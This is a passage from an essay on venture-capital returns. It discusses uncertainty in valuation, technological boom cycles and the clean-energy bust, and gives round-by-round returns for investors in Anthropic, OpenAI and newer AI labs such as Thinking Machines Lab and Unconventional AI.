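But a company can be overpriced even when most investors avoid it. Suppose ten investors look at a start-up. Eight refuse to invest, one thinks it is worth $10 million and one thinks it is worth $40 million. The founders can raise money from the last one alone, who may well be the most mistaken of the ten. The more investors disagree about a company's value, the higher the highest estimate is likely to be.

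Uncertainty can also make a company worth more. A company certain to grow 10% a year for 20 years ends up 6.7 times as large. A company equally likely to grow 20% a year or not at all has the same average growth rate, but it ends up 19.7 times as large on average, because in the good case it grows to 38 times its original size. A buyer who understands this will pay more for the uncertain company. So an uncertain company is underpriced only if investors avoid it more than its prospects justify, and deciding whether they do takes the kind of judgement Knight had in mind.

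### Why share prices rise and then fall

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which this effect of uncertainty helps produce what looks like a bubble, even though every investor is rational.

In the model, a new technology appears, and nobody knows whether it would make the economy more or less productive. Switching the whole economy to it at once would be too risky, so a few small companies try it first, and everyone learns from their results. If the technology looks good enough after eight years, the rest of the economy adopts it for good.

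At first, a failure would hurt only the small companies. Investors can spread that risk across many holdings, so they don't demand a high return for taking it. While wide adoption remains very unlikely, the value of a company using the technology, relative to its capital, is

value / capital = c × e^(A × m + ½ × A² × s²)

where m is the expected gain in productivity, s is the uncertainty about that gain, A grows with the years left for it to compound, and c covers everything else. With the values Pástor and Veronesi chose, A starts at about 26 and s at 4 percentage points, so uncertainty alone raises the company's value by about 73%.

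Good news about the technology raises expected profits, and share prices climb. But it also makes wide adoption more likely, and if the whole economy depends on the technology, a disappointment would hurt almost every investment at once. Investors can't diversify that risk away, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the same expected profits. In the formula, the uncertainty term turns negative once adoption is certain.

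For example, a company that will pay $10 million a year forever is worth $200 million to investors who require a 5% return. If good news raises the expected payment to $15 million, the value rises to $300 million. If those investors then require a 10% return, the value falls to $150 million, even though the technology is doing better than they first expected.

Pástor and Veronesi ran the model 50,000 times, and the economy adopted the technology in only about 2% of the runs. In those runs, share prices typically rose and then fell, and on the average path the fall took five years. Investors never expected the fall, and across all the runs they earned a fair return for their risk. The rise and fall appears when someone looks back at only the technologies that succeeded.

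If the model is right, investors can't profit from a simple timing rule. Early shares aren't a bargain, because their price already includes the value of uncertainty, and nobody can recognise the peak until it has passed. Early investors do have the advantage of being able to reduce their risk by diversifying. Those who buy after prices fall can expect higher returns, but only as compensation for a risk they share with everyone else.

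The internet boom fits the model fairly well. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose and fell much more than the older New York exchanges, and its sensitivity to the overall market doubled between 1997 and 2002. American railway shares behaved similarly in the 1850s. Korteweg and Sorensen's venture data also fit, with no clear link to the stock market at the seed stage but a strong one for late-stage companies. But ordinary speculation would also make prices rise and fall, and two episodes aren't enough to rule it out.

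Economists also have difficulty telling whether current prices are a bubble. A common test is whether share prices grow explosively relative to dividends. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) finds no bubble in the AI rally of 2020 to 2025 after removing the part of the rise that measures of technological progress can explain. The result depends on the choice of measures, and it concerns listed shares, not start-ups.

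### Speculation first, wide use later

Perez gives speculation a much larger role. She argues that capitalism has gone through five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each with two halves that last roughly 20 to 30 years apiece. In the first half, which she calls installation, financiers invest heavily in the new technology and its infrastructure until a crash ends the boom. In the second half, deployment, established producers and governments spread the technology through the rest of the economy.

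| Revolution and starting date | Speculative boom | Slump | Period of wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and water power, 1771 | Canals | 1793–97 | British growth in the early 1800s |
| Steam and railways, 1829 | Railways | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering, 1875 | Infrastructure abroad, funded from London | 1890–95 | Belle Époque |
| Oil, cars and mass production, 1908 | The 1920s | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | Post-war boom |
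| Computing and telecommunications, 1971 | Internet shares, then the credit boom | From 2007 | Not yet begun in 2012 |

For a venture investor, the cycle suggests buying early in the installation period, before money floods in, and avoiding the last years of the boom. Later investors may still fund something useful, since other companies can use a railway or a cable network long after its first shareholders have lost their money. *The Benefits of Bubbles*, an essay in the technology newsletter Stratechery, describes spending in the installation period as necessary but not always financially wise.

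It is hard to know where one is in the cycle. According to Stratechery, the introduction to Perez's 2002 book treats the dot-com crash as the turning point between the two halves. By 2012 she had added the financial crisis of 2007–08. In 2019 she compared the present to the 1930s and wrote that there had been two frenzies but no golden age. The theory is not much help to a ten-year fund if its author can't place the turning point to within about 15 years.

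The start of a revolution is just as hard to identify. Many people see AI as a new revolution, but Perez places it within the computing revolution, much as plastics arrived in the middle of the age of mass production. The difference matters to investors, including Neumann, who has applied Perez's cycle to AI. If Perez is right, AI is arriving late in a revolution, when established companies should do well, but if AI has begun its own revolution, the best years for start-ups may be just starting.

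Avoiding the end of a boom can also be expensive. Sequoia made its investment in Google less than a year before the Nasdaq peaked.

### Companies that got their start in a boom

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tested whether investors simply back worse companies when money is plentiful. They checked how 12,285 American start-ups that raised a first seed or Series A round between 1985 and 2004 had fared by the end of 2010. They divided those 20 years into three periods, and called a quarter active if investors funded more new companies in it than in that period's median quarter.

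As in the cloud-computing study, larger successes alongside more failures would suggest that investors were taking bigger risks, not just backing worse companies.

| | First funded in an active quarter | First funded in a less active quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average first round | $5.9m | $4.3m |
| Went bankrupt | 32% | 18% |
| Listed on the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing, before new money | $376m | $200m |
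| Patents filed in first three years (listed companies) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years (listed companies) | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Start-ups funded in busy quarters seem to have been riskier bets. A start-up from a busy quarter (the 75th percentile) had a 35% chance of failing, compared with 20% for one from a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile), but was worth $54 million more if it listed. The differences remained after Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf adjusted for industry, period, location and the amount raised. For the values at listing, they also compared companies that listed in the same year and adjusted for revenue, age and the level of the Nasdaq. The link with failure was weaker, but still present, when they left out 1998 to 2000.

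New technology could have caused both the boom and the risky companies. To check, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used earlier fundraising by buyout funds, much as Gompers and Lerner did in their study of prices. They found an even stronger pattern. The same investors also changed what they backed from one market to another. So plentiful money seems to make investors more willing to back unusual companies, as the theory of financing risk predicts.

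Investors in active quarters may have earned only slightly higher returns. Multiplying the chance of a listing by the average value gives $37.6 million per start-up from an active quarter and $26 million per start-up from a quieter one, a difference of 45%. But first rounds were 37% larger in active quarters. If investors bought the same share of each company, they also paid valuations 37% higher, which leaves them only about 5% better off. Any extra dilution in later rounds would reduce that gain.

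Even that small advantage may not be real. The $176 million gap in the table shrinks to $54 million after adjusting for listing dates and other factors. With the smaller gap, companies from active quarters would have listed at $254 million instead of $376 million. They would then have been worth $25.4 million per start-up funded, slightly less than the others.

These rough sums leave out acquisitions, and the study has no data on what investors paid or received, so it can't show whether the gains covered the failures and the higher prices. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only experienced investors made money from their more unusual investments. Less experienced investors had about as many extra failures in hot markets as experienced ones did, but their successes were no larger than in quiet markets.

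### Clean energy from 2006 to 2011

Clean energy seemed very promising to venture investors because fuel prices were rising, governments were offering subsidies, and several solar companies had just listed at high valuations. John Doerr of Kleiner Perkins said in 2007 that green technology was "bigger than the Internet". Investors put $123 million into the first rounds of 16 clean-energy companies in 2006 and nearly $1 billion into those of more than 100 in 2008, according to Clean Energy Trust, which supports such companies.

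*Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) estimates that venture firms spent more than $25 billion on clean energy between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it. More than 90% of the clean energy companies that raised a Series A after 2007 failed to return the money those investors had put in.

The results differed greatly by type of company:

| Type of clean-energy company | Returned to Series A investors per dollar |
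|---|---|
| Software, including software-based devices | about $3.50 |
| Project finance and installation | $0.25 |
| Other, such as recycling and consulting | $0.20 |
| New materials, chemicals and processes | $0.17 |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 |

All of these companies faced the same financial crisis and the same fall in natural gas prices, so bad luck with the economy can't fully explain the losses. But software did well partly because of a few large successes. One was Nest, which made a thermostat that learned when to heat a house and which Google bought for $3.2 billion. If Nest were counted as a software company rather than a clean-energy company, the return on clean-energy companies funded in 2010 would fall from a gain of 45% a year to a loss of 23% a year.

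The estimates are also rough. Gaddy and colleagues used public data, assumed that Series A investors owned 12% of each company at exit, and counted a company as worthless after three years without a new round or a sale. That rule penalizes slow-moving hardware companies, some of which may have succeeded later. The study's dates exclude Tesla, whose 2004 Series A investors had made about 26 times their money when it listed in 2010. But one such success would not have made up for the losses in most portfolios, and investors had already begun moving to energy software and efficiency by the time Global Corporate Venturing published *venture capital troubles in clean energy* (2010).

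### What software had that solar panels lacked

One difference was the cost of testing. Gaddy and colleagues estimate that investors had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to learn whether a clean-energy company had a chance of succeeding, about ten times the cost of a comparable software experiment. Many companies built factories while they were still developing the technology. Better Place raised nearly $1 billion to build electric cars and a charging network, then went bankrupt. By the time investors learned that a company was failing, it had already spent most of their money.

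New materials also took longer to reach the market than the three to five years that venture investors like to wait for an exit. The delay hurt start-ups because their competitors kept improving. Solyndra, Nanosolar and Miasole were developing thin solar panels to replace the usual silicon ones, but they couldn't match the scale of the silicon manufacturers, and a glut of Chinese panels lowered prices.

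Suppose a start-up finds a way to make solar panels for $2 a watt when ordinary panels sell for $3. If the price has fallen to $1.50 by the time its factory opens, the company loses 50 cents on every watt, even though its technology works as promised. Customers don't care which company's panel made their electricity, so they buy the cheapest and benefit from the lower price. A software company can more easily charge for what makes its product different, and it doesn't need a new factory to serve more customers.

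Clean-energy start-ups also had fewer buyers than drug companies, which can often sell a half-finished project. Utilities and industrial companies avoided risky purchases, and oil companies such as Shell and BP were leaving solar power. Gaddy and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of clean-energy companies sold on good terms, compared with 6% of medical companies. That gap is too small to explain much by itself. Patents probably also mattered, since a new drug may have no close substitute, while a new solar panel has to compete with every other source of electricity.

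Pástor and Veronesi make a similar point about technology in general. A new technology can raise productivity permanently, but it usually raises profits only until competition passes the gains on to workers and customers. An early investor needs the company to earn those profits, or sell itself to someone who expects them, before competition erodes them.

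## How early and late backers of the leading AI companies have fared

OpenAI and Anthropic sold their first shares when they were research groups with little or no revenue, and each is now worth more than $1 trillion. Their first shareholders have made hundreds of times their money on paper, which fits the argument for investing early. But investors who waited until both companies were famous have also done extremely well, which is harder to explain with that argument.

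### Anthropic, round by round

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 a share. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) describes the listing as the largest stock-market debut on record.

The table compares the listing price with the share price in each earlier round, as given in Forge's *Anthropic stock*. Forge's prices predate a 10-for-1 share split in September, which Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026) reported, so the $83 listing price equals $830 before the split. Series A investors paid $2.57 a share before the split and made 323 times their money.

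| Round | Some of the backers | Post-money valuation | Stake left after dilution | Return multiple | Yearly return | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, May 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt | $0.6bn | 13% | 323x | 187% | $40bn |
| Series B, April 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried, Google | $4.0bn | 20% | 74x | 157% | $72bn |
| Series C, May 2023 | Spark, Menlo, Sound Ventures | $4.6bn | 22% | 74x | 243% | $33bn |
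| Series D, October 2023 | Google | $14.6bn | 27% | 28x | 196% | $28bn |
| Series E, March 2025 | Lightspeed, Bessemer | $61.5bn | 61% | 14.8x | 383% | $40bn |
| Series F, September 2025 | Iconiq, Fidelity | $183bn | 72% | 5.9x | 333% | $61bn |
| Series G, February 2026 | GIC, Coatue, Founders Fund | $380bn | 81% | 3.2x | 359% | $64bn |
| Series H, May 2026 | Altimeter, Sequoia | $965bn | 91% | 1.4x | 105% | $24bn |

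The fourth column shows roughly how much of an investor's original percentage remained at the listing. It is only an estimate because the valuations may be based on different ways of counting shares. The multiples allow for dilution, since they compare share prices. The last column covers everyone who bought at the round's main price, and leaves out some shares that Anthropic issued at lower prices. Forge dates the Series B to February 2023, but Anthropic announced most of it in April 2022, so the table uses the earlier date.

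PitchBook found that Anthropic's valuation rose 5.3-fold in the eight months between its Series F and Series H, but the value of a Series F share rose only 4.2-fold because of dilution.

Founders Fund, whose manifesto argued for investing in unpopular companies, was among the buyers at a $380 billion valuation. When the company listed nine months later, those shares were worth 3.2 times what the fund had paid.

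### Which investors did best

The Series A has the highest multiple in the table, the Series E has the highest yearly return, and the Series B has the largest total gain.

Yearly returns make late investments look better than they were, because they leave out what the investors' money earned beforehand. Someone who bought Series A shares in May 2021 would have had 323 times the original sum by the listing. Someone who instead earned 10% a year in the stock market from May 2021 until March 2025, then put everything into the Series E, would have had about 21 times. The yearly figures for the Series G and Series H also scale up gains made in less than a year, which investors can't count on repeating.

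Investors who could put in a lot of money tend to have larger total gains. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, Sound Ventures, a firm the actor Ashton Kutcher co-founded, turned $435 million into $7 billion. Iconiq invested more than $6 billion from 2025 onwards, and its stake is worth over $26 billion. Sound Ventures made about 16 times its money and Iconiq about four times, but Iconiq gained roughly three times as many dollars.

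Amazon and Google hold the largest outside stakes in Anthropic, together worth about $316 billion. Both also sell computing power to Anthropic, so they had reasons to invest that a venture fund doesn't have. None of Anthropic's more than 400 venture investors owns more than 5% of the company.

Even the Series A was expensive for an early bet. It valued the company at $623 million, around 30 times the valuation of a company raising a seed round at $20 million. A small investor in that round could still have turned $100,000 into $32 million. But the company was not unknown, and the buyers Forge lists include several wealthy individuals from the technology industry.

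### Why the late rounds were still cheap

Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than its share price. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts the company's annualised revenue at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $47 billion in May 2026. The Series E investors therefore paid around 60 times annualised revenue and the Series H investors about 21 times, although the valuation had risen almost 16-fold.

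This fits George and Rodriguez's argument in *Modelbusters*, and also Thiel's claim that investors set the price too low after a steep rise.

Notable Capital, which mostly invests in young companies, put about 10% of the American part of its fund into Anthropic's Series E, according to TechCrunch's account as retold in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026). The firm had never invested at such a high valuation in 25 years. Anthropic was then behind OpenAI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong rival model. At 15 times its cost, the investment alone would return about one and a half times the American part of the fund, so it passed Thiel's test even though Anthropic was a late-stage company.

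### OpenAI, from donations to $1.25 trillion

OpenAI's first backers earned no financial return. The company started as a nonprofit, so people such as Reid Hoffman and Thiel were technically donors, as Forge explains.

OpenAI is still private. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's latest round values the company at $1.25 trillion, including the new money. That is about $1,000 a share if OpenAI has issued few other shares since March. The table compares this estimate with the earlier prices in Forge's *OpenAI stock*.

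| Date | Some of the backers | Post-money valuation | Stake left after dilution | Return multiple | Yearly return | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft, Sequoia | $1.9bn | 30% | 191x | 105% | $37bn |
| April 2023 | Thrive, Founders Fund | $28bn | 33% | 15x | 114% | $2bn |
| April 2024 | Undisclosed | $87bn | 46% | 6.7x | 109% | $2bn |
| October 2024 | Thrive, Microsoft | $157bn | 67% | 5.3x | 122% | $58bn |
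| March 2025 | SoftBank, Thrive | $300bn | 78% | 3.3x | 109% | $93bn |
| October 2025 | SoftBank, MGX, Thrive | $500bn | 85% | 2.1x | 98% | n/a |
| March 2026 | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | $852bn | 99% | 1.5x | 86% | $55bn |

The October 2025 row shows the share deal that Fortune (2025) reported at a $500 billion valuation. Forge lists a round that December at the same valuation and $47.14 a share, which would imply about ten times as many shares as OpenAI had in the next round. The table uses $471.40, on the assumption that the decimal point was misplaced. The 2019 figure is also less certain than the others, because OpenAI changed its corporate structure in 2025.

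Early and late investors have earned surprisingly similar yearly returns. OpenAI's share price has roughly doubled every year since 2019, so early investors did better mainly because they held their shares for longer. OpenAI's growth has barely slowed so far, unlike that of the companies in Othman's model.

Microsoft probably has the largest gain of any backer. It has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and owned 27% of the company after the 2025 restructuring. If it has not bought or sold a significant number of shares since then, its stake is now about 23%. At the latest valuation, that would be worth around $285 billion, or 22 times what it invested.

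The newest investors have been more cautious. OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but raised money at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). It had hoped to raise about $30 billion, then cut its target to $20 billion, and had secured about $11 billion by early November.

### How much of this is cash

Venture funds seem to have taken almost no cash out of Anthropic's listing. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that the offering eventually raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company. The seven founders each sold about $280 million of shares, which accounts for the rest.

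Sequoia, Lightspeed and Iconiq were among the venture firms planning to buy billions of dollars' worth of additional shares in Anthropic's IPO, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices today as early VCs line up 10x returns*. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reports that at least four venture firms were in line to make at least ten times their money. Until the firms sell their shares or distribute them to their limited partners, these gains raise a fund's TVPI but not its DPI.

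Paper gains can also appear in company profits. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion because new investors had paid a higher price, though it received no cash from the increase.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 when the company listed and ended their second day, the last of that trading week, at $88.91, a 20% loss for anyone who bought at the open. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the shares fell to roughly $82 before rising above $110 on 1 December. Series A investors have more than 300 times their money at either price, while Series H investors have 1.4 times theirs at the lower price and 1.9 times at the higher.

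Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, argues against judging the listing by two such volatile weeks. The record of earlier listings is not encouraging for new buyers, though it is short. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*, looked at the six biggest technology listings from Facebook's onward. Six months after listing, five were below their first-day closing price, and three lost more than half their value within a year.

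One of Anthropic's largest early investors had to sell long before the listing. FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, put about $500 million into the Series B and went bankrupt in November 2022. Its administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, or 2.7 times their cost, according to court filings. At the listing price, those shares would have been worth about $37 billion. So roughly half of the Series B gain in the table went to the late investors who bought FTX's shares.

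Dina cites a Financial Times report that the listing will also lift lesser-known venture firms above famous rivals in industry rankings. But one such ranking, the Strebulaev–Jackson ranking published in October 2026, doesn't measure fund returns, so a high place on it doesn't show how much limited partners would have earned after fees, losses and the price of each stake.

### Where the money went in 2026

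Crunchbase counted about $510 billion of venture funding worldwide in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic raised about 43% of it in three rounds. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May. In the United States, PitchBook found that rounds of $100 million or more accounted for 87.5% of venture dollars.

Some of this money had not yet arrived. Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's commitment to OpenAI depended on conditions such as a stock-market listing before the end of 2028. Nvidia and SoftBank had each promised another $20 billion, due in July and October. Without that $75 billion, the two AI companies' share of the half-year total falls from 43% to about a third.

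Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed $110 billion of the $122 billion in OpenAI's round, so most of that money didn't come from venture funds either. Amazon and Nvidia also sell chips or computing power to AI companies, so their investments can help customers pay for those products. Such investors may accept a price that a venture fund would find too high.

Because of this concentration, very few of the dollars invested in these companies earned the returns the companies are famous for. About 83% of the money in the Anthropic table arrived in 2026. Across all rounds, the average dollar invested returned $4.40, compared with $323 for the Series A. That average is still excellent, especially since most of the money had been invested for less than ten months.

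### Whether money can buy a lasting lead

David George of Andreessen Horowitz suggests why backing the leaders may keep working. An AI company can spend new money on computing power, which directly improves its product. A better product attracts more customers, and the revenue and growth prospects they bring help the company raise more money. If he is right, a lead grows over time, and a company far ahead of its rivals could be a better investment than a cheap one trying to catch up.

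Anthropic's recent results partly fit this argument. It earned $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, up from 68 cents a year earlier. EconoTimes also reports that the typical customer was spending about nine times as much as the year before.

But an investor who followed the argument in March 2025 would have chosen OpenAI over Anthropic and earned a lower return. OpenAI raised money that month at a valuation of $300 billion, and Anthropic at $61.5 billion. OpenAI had the better-known product and took in roughly nine times as much money. Anthropic's investors have since made 14.8 times their money, compared with 3.3 times for OpenAI's. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and OpenAI had $10 billion, although the two companies' accounting differs.

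Anthropic also built its lead without spending most of the money it raised. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's listing documents, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The recent rounds therefore can't explain much of its success so far. They may matter more in future, because Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times the cash it had before the listing.

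Rivals can also catch up for less than the leader spent to get ahead. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that half of a model's lead on standard tests disappears within six to 12 months. At that rate, a lead of eight points would shrink to two in one to two years unless the company released a better model. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have narrowed the gap with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

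Falling costs make the problem worse. If a company spends $10 billion on the best model in the world, and a year later the same quality costs a tenth as much, a rival can match it for $1 billion. The leader has to earn back most of its $10 billion in that year, or keep its customers for some reason other than quality.

PitchBook thinks Anthropic's customers have a reason to stay. Large companies have built its coding tool, Claude Code, into the systems they use to test and release software, so changing supplier takes much more work than swapping one model for another. At the time of the note, Claude Code had 54% of the market for AI coding tools in large companies. That share made it hard to displace, but it also left Anthropic dependent on a single market. If PitchBook is right, an AI company's lasting advantage comes more from its customers' habits and systems than from how much computing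 power it can buy.

Growth is also slowing as Anthropic gets larger. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for all of 2025 and $11.5 billion in one quarter of 2026. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by about half in the third.

Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in George's argument, because it invested in OpenAI's March 2026 round and manages funds so large that they need to put big sums into big companies. George could still be right, but if other investors believe him, the leaders' share prices will already include the value of a compounding lead. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at $83 would need the company to be worth about $15 trillion to make ten times their money, even with no further dilution.

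### AI companies that did badly

OpenAI and Anthropic are the leading companies because they succeeded, but investors in 2021 or 2023 had to choose without knowing they would. In April 2024, Bessemer warned in a memo that it could lose some or all of its money if Anthropic missed its targets. Bessemer's stake was worth about $10 billion at the listing. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank chose not to invest in Anthropic in 2023 and now calls the decision a mistake.

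Other AI companies that raised large sums in the same years have done badly:

- Character.AI, a chatbot company, reached a $1 billion valuation in March 2023 in a round that Andreessen Horowitz led. It went bankrupt in October 2026, and a buyer agreed to pay a little over $32 million for its platform at auction.
- Builder.ai, which promised to use AI to build apps for businesses, raised $250 million in May 2023, the same month as Anthropic's Series C. It became insolvent two years later.
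- Dataminr, which uses AI to spot breaking news and emergencies, raised money at $4.1 billion in March 2021, two months before Anthropic's Series A. Forge's estimate of its share price in October 2026 was $7.50, or 83% below the $44 that investors paid in that round.

Investors don't always lose their money when a company fails. In 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and part of that money bought out the early shareholders at a profit. Someone who looked only at the auction price would think those shareholders had lost almost everything. Forge's price for Dataminr is also uncertain, because it may be based on very few trades.

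Early investors in Anthropic could have backed far more failed companies than late investors without losing money overall. Suppose an investor put equal amounts into Anthropic and each of a number of other AI companies, and the others all failed completely. At Anthropic's listing price, a Series A investor would have broken even with about 320 failures, a Series C investor with about 70, a Series E investor with 13, a Series F investor with four and a Series G investor with two. A Series H investor would have lost money overall with even one failure.

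Late investors, however, had much better evidence. By March 2025, they had only a few leading AI developers to choose from and could compare their products and revenue. Someone who split the money equally between Anthropic and OpenAI that month would have made about nine times the total without deciding which was better. In May 2021, an investor would have had to pick Anthropic out of thousands of young companies and be among the few it allowed to invest.

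## New bets around general-purpose AI

An investor who missed the early rounds at OpenAI and Anthropic can look for the next company that might grow as fast. Some candidates are new research labs that train their own general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Others supply the industry with chips and tools, or build products on someone else's models.

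Early bets work best when a cheap test reveals a lot, rivals can't easily copy a good result, and other investors haven't noticed the company. AI companies differ widely on the first two conditions, but other investors notice nearly all of them.

### What investors already pay

The median valuation of the most expensive 5% of seed rounds rose from $62 million to $174 million in the year to early 2026. Walker reports that the companies raising these rounds are mostly new AI laboratories, suppliers of chips and data centres, and makers of programming tools.

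Some AI companies have raised seed rounds far larger than usual. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a valuation of more than $10 billion, and then in December 2025 the chip company Unconventional AI raised $475 million at a reported valuation of $4.5 billion. *Most Founders Should Ignore the 475M Seed Round Headlines* (Walker, 2025) puts the median seed round at just under $4 million.

An investor who buys in at a $4.5 billion valuation needs a $45 billion exit to make ten times the money and a $450 billion exit to make 100 times, even if the company never issues another share. If later rounds halve the investor's stake, the required exit values double.

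| Entry valuation | Example | Exit for 10x, stake halved | Exit for 100x, stake halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | The seed company in the earlier examples | $400m | $4bn |
| $174m | Median of the most expensive 5% of seed rounds | $3.5bn | $35bn |
| $4.5bn | Unconventional AI | $90bn | $900bn |
| $10bn | Thinking Machines, at the least | $200bn | $2tn |

Suppose an investor buys companies at either $20 million or $4.5 billion each, and every company later either sells for $90 billion or returns nothing. To average a 3x return, the investor needs one in 1,500 of the $20 million companies to succeed, but three in 20 of the $4.5 billion ones.

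Assuming that dilution only halves the stake may also be optimistic for companies that need this much money. Anthropic's Series A investors kept about 13% of their original percentage. With that much dilution, Unconventional's seed investors would need an exit of about $350 billion to make ten times their money, and $3.5 trillion to make 100 times.

In the PitchBook figures that Dina reported, AI companies are valued at about twice as much as other companies at Series A and 6.6 times as much from Series D onwards, when the median AI company is worth $3.95 billion before new money. In 2026 the median AI company's valuation rose 2.2-fold between rounds, compared with 1.6-fold for other companies. Three such rises would turn a twofold gap at Series A into a fivefold gap at Series D, so faster growth between rounds could account for most of the later gap. The figures for growth between rounds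 leave out companies that couldn't raise another round.

High prices may be justified if AI companies can grow much larger than others. At a conference reported on in *Top AI investors say maybe it's a bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2025), Cathy Gao of Sapphire Ventures said that some valuations had far outrun the companies' results. She also said that the companies were growing faster than any before them, so nobody could say how big they might get.

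*A Crisis Moment for Seed VC*, by the seed firm NextView, gives a less flattering explanation. It argues that nearly all investors now believe in both the power law and AI, so large funds try to back every company that might become enormous and care little about the price. NextView competes with those funds, so it has an interest in criticizing them. But if NextView is right, the argument for early bets, which depended on most investors underestimating the biggest winners, has become less useful because so many people accept it.

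### New research laboratories

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Thinking Machines Inkling* that the lab admitted Inkling was not the best model available. The lab made it open-weight and built it for businesses to adapt to their own needs.

This first test showed that the team could build a large working model, but it revealed much less about whether customers would pay enough to justify the lab's valuation. Google's founders, by contrast, had raised only about $1 million when they learned that people liked their search engine.

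Rivals can study an open-weight model and hire the people who made it. A third of the team at Mira Murati's startup has left, some of them for Meta, according to the Russian news report *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026). Character.AI's shareholders got money back when Google paid to hire the company's founders, but employees can also leave a laboratory without anyone paying its investors.

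Even so, Thinking Machines Lab's valuation has kept rising. In September 2026, the lab was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) traces the news to Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its limited partners about the talks. In November, the lab began raising $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation after talks at a $50 billion valuation failed, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, an automatically written Chinese news brief.

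At that price, the seed investors would have a paper gain of three to four times their money. Investors who paid $10 billion for each laboratory would break even if one in four reached $40 billion and the rest became worthless.

The $40 billion figure is weaker evidence than a price agreed by venture funds alone, because Nvidia, which sells chips to AI laboratories, was expected to supply about half the money.

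Some new laboratories hope to need fewer chips. Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025, is trying to train AI with less data and computing power. If its methods work, a fairly small experiment might show it. But a larger laboratory that learned of them could use them with far more computing power.

Here too, investors have committed money without waiting for a cheap test. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the lab raised $1 billion in October 2026 at four times its January valuation, which would put the January valuation at about $1.5 billion. If the $6 billion includes the new money, the older shares were worth $5 billion in total, and the January investors' shares were worth at most about 3.3 times what they paid.

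Laboratories can now raise such sums before they have shown any results. In early December 2026 Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised a $1.2 billion seed round for Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science with AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news feed citing the Financial Times, says the company has hired 43 people, so it has raised about $28 million per employee. Investors are betting on Dean's record, much as the Chicago firm in Jang and Kaplan's study bet on teams, though his record is far longer than most founders'.

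### Chip makers and other suppliers

Unconventional AI wants to replace much of the circuitry in today's AI chips with oscillators, small devices that send out a signal at regular intervals. Ordinary processors already use oscillators to keep time. In a conference presentation, the company's Krishnamoorthy said the goal was to improve energy efficiency 1,000-fold within five years.

Unconventional AI's first public result came in June 2026, about six months after its seed round. *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (Deutscher, 2026) describes six models that generate images using between 1,024 and 16,384 linked oscillators. Engineers adjusted the oscillators until their combined signals produced pictures. The oscillators were simulated in software because the company has not yet shown a physical chip.

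The pictures were about as good as those that some well-known image generators, including Google's BigGAN, produced when they first appeared. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* notes that the company cautioned that the comparison was only approximate.

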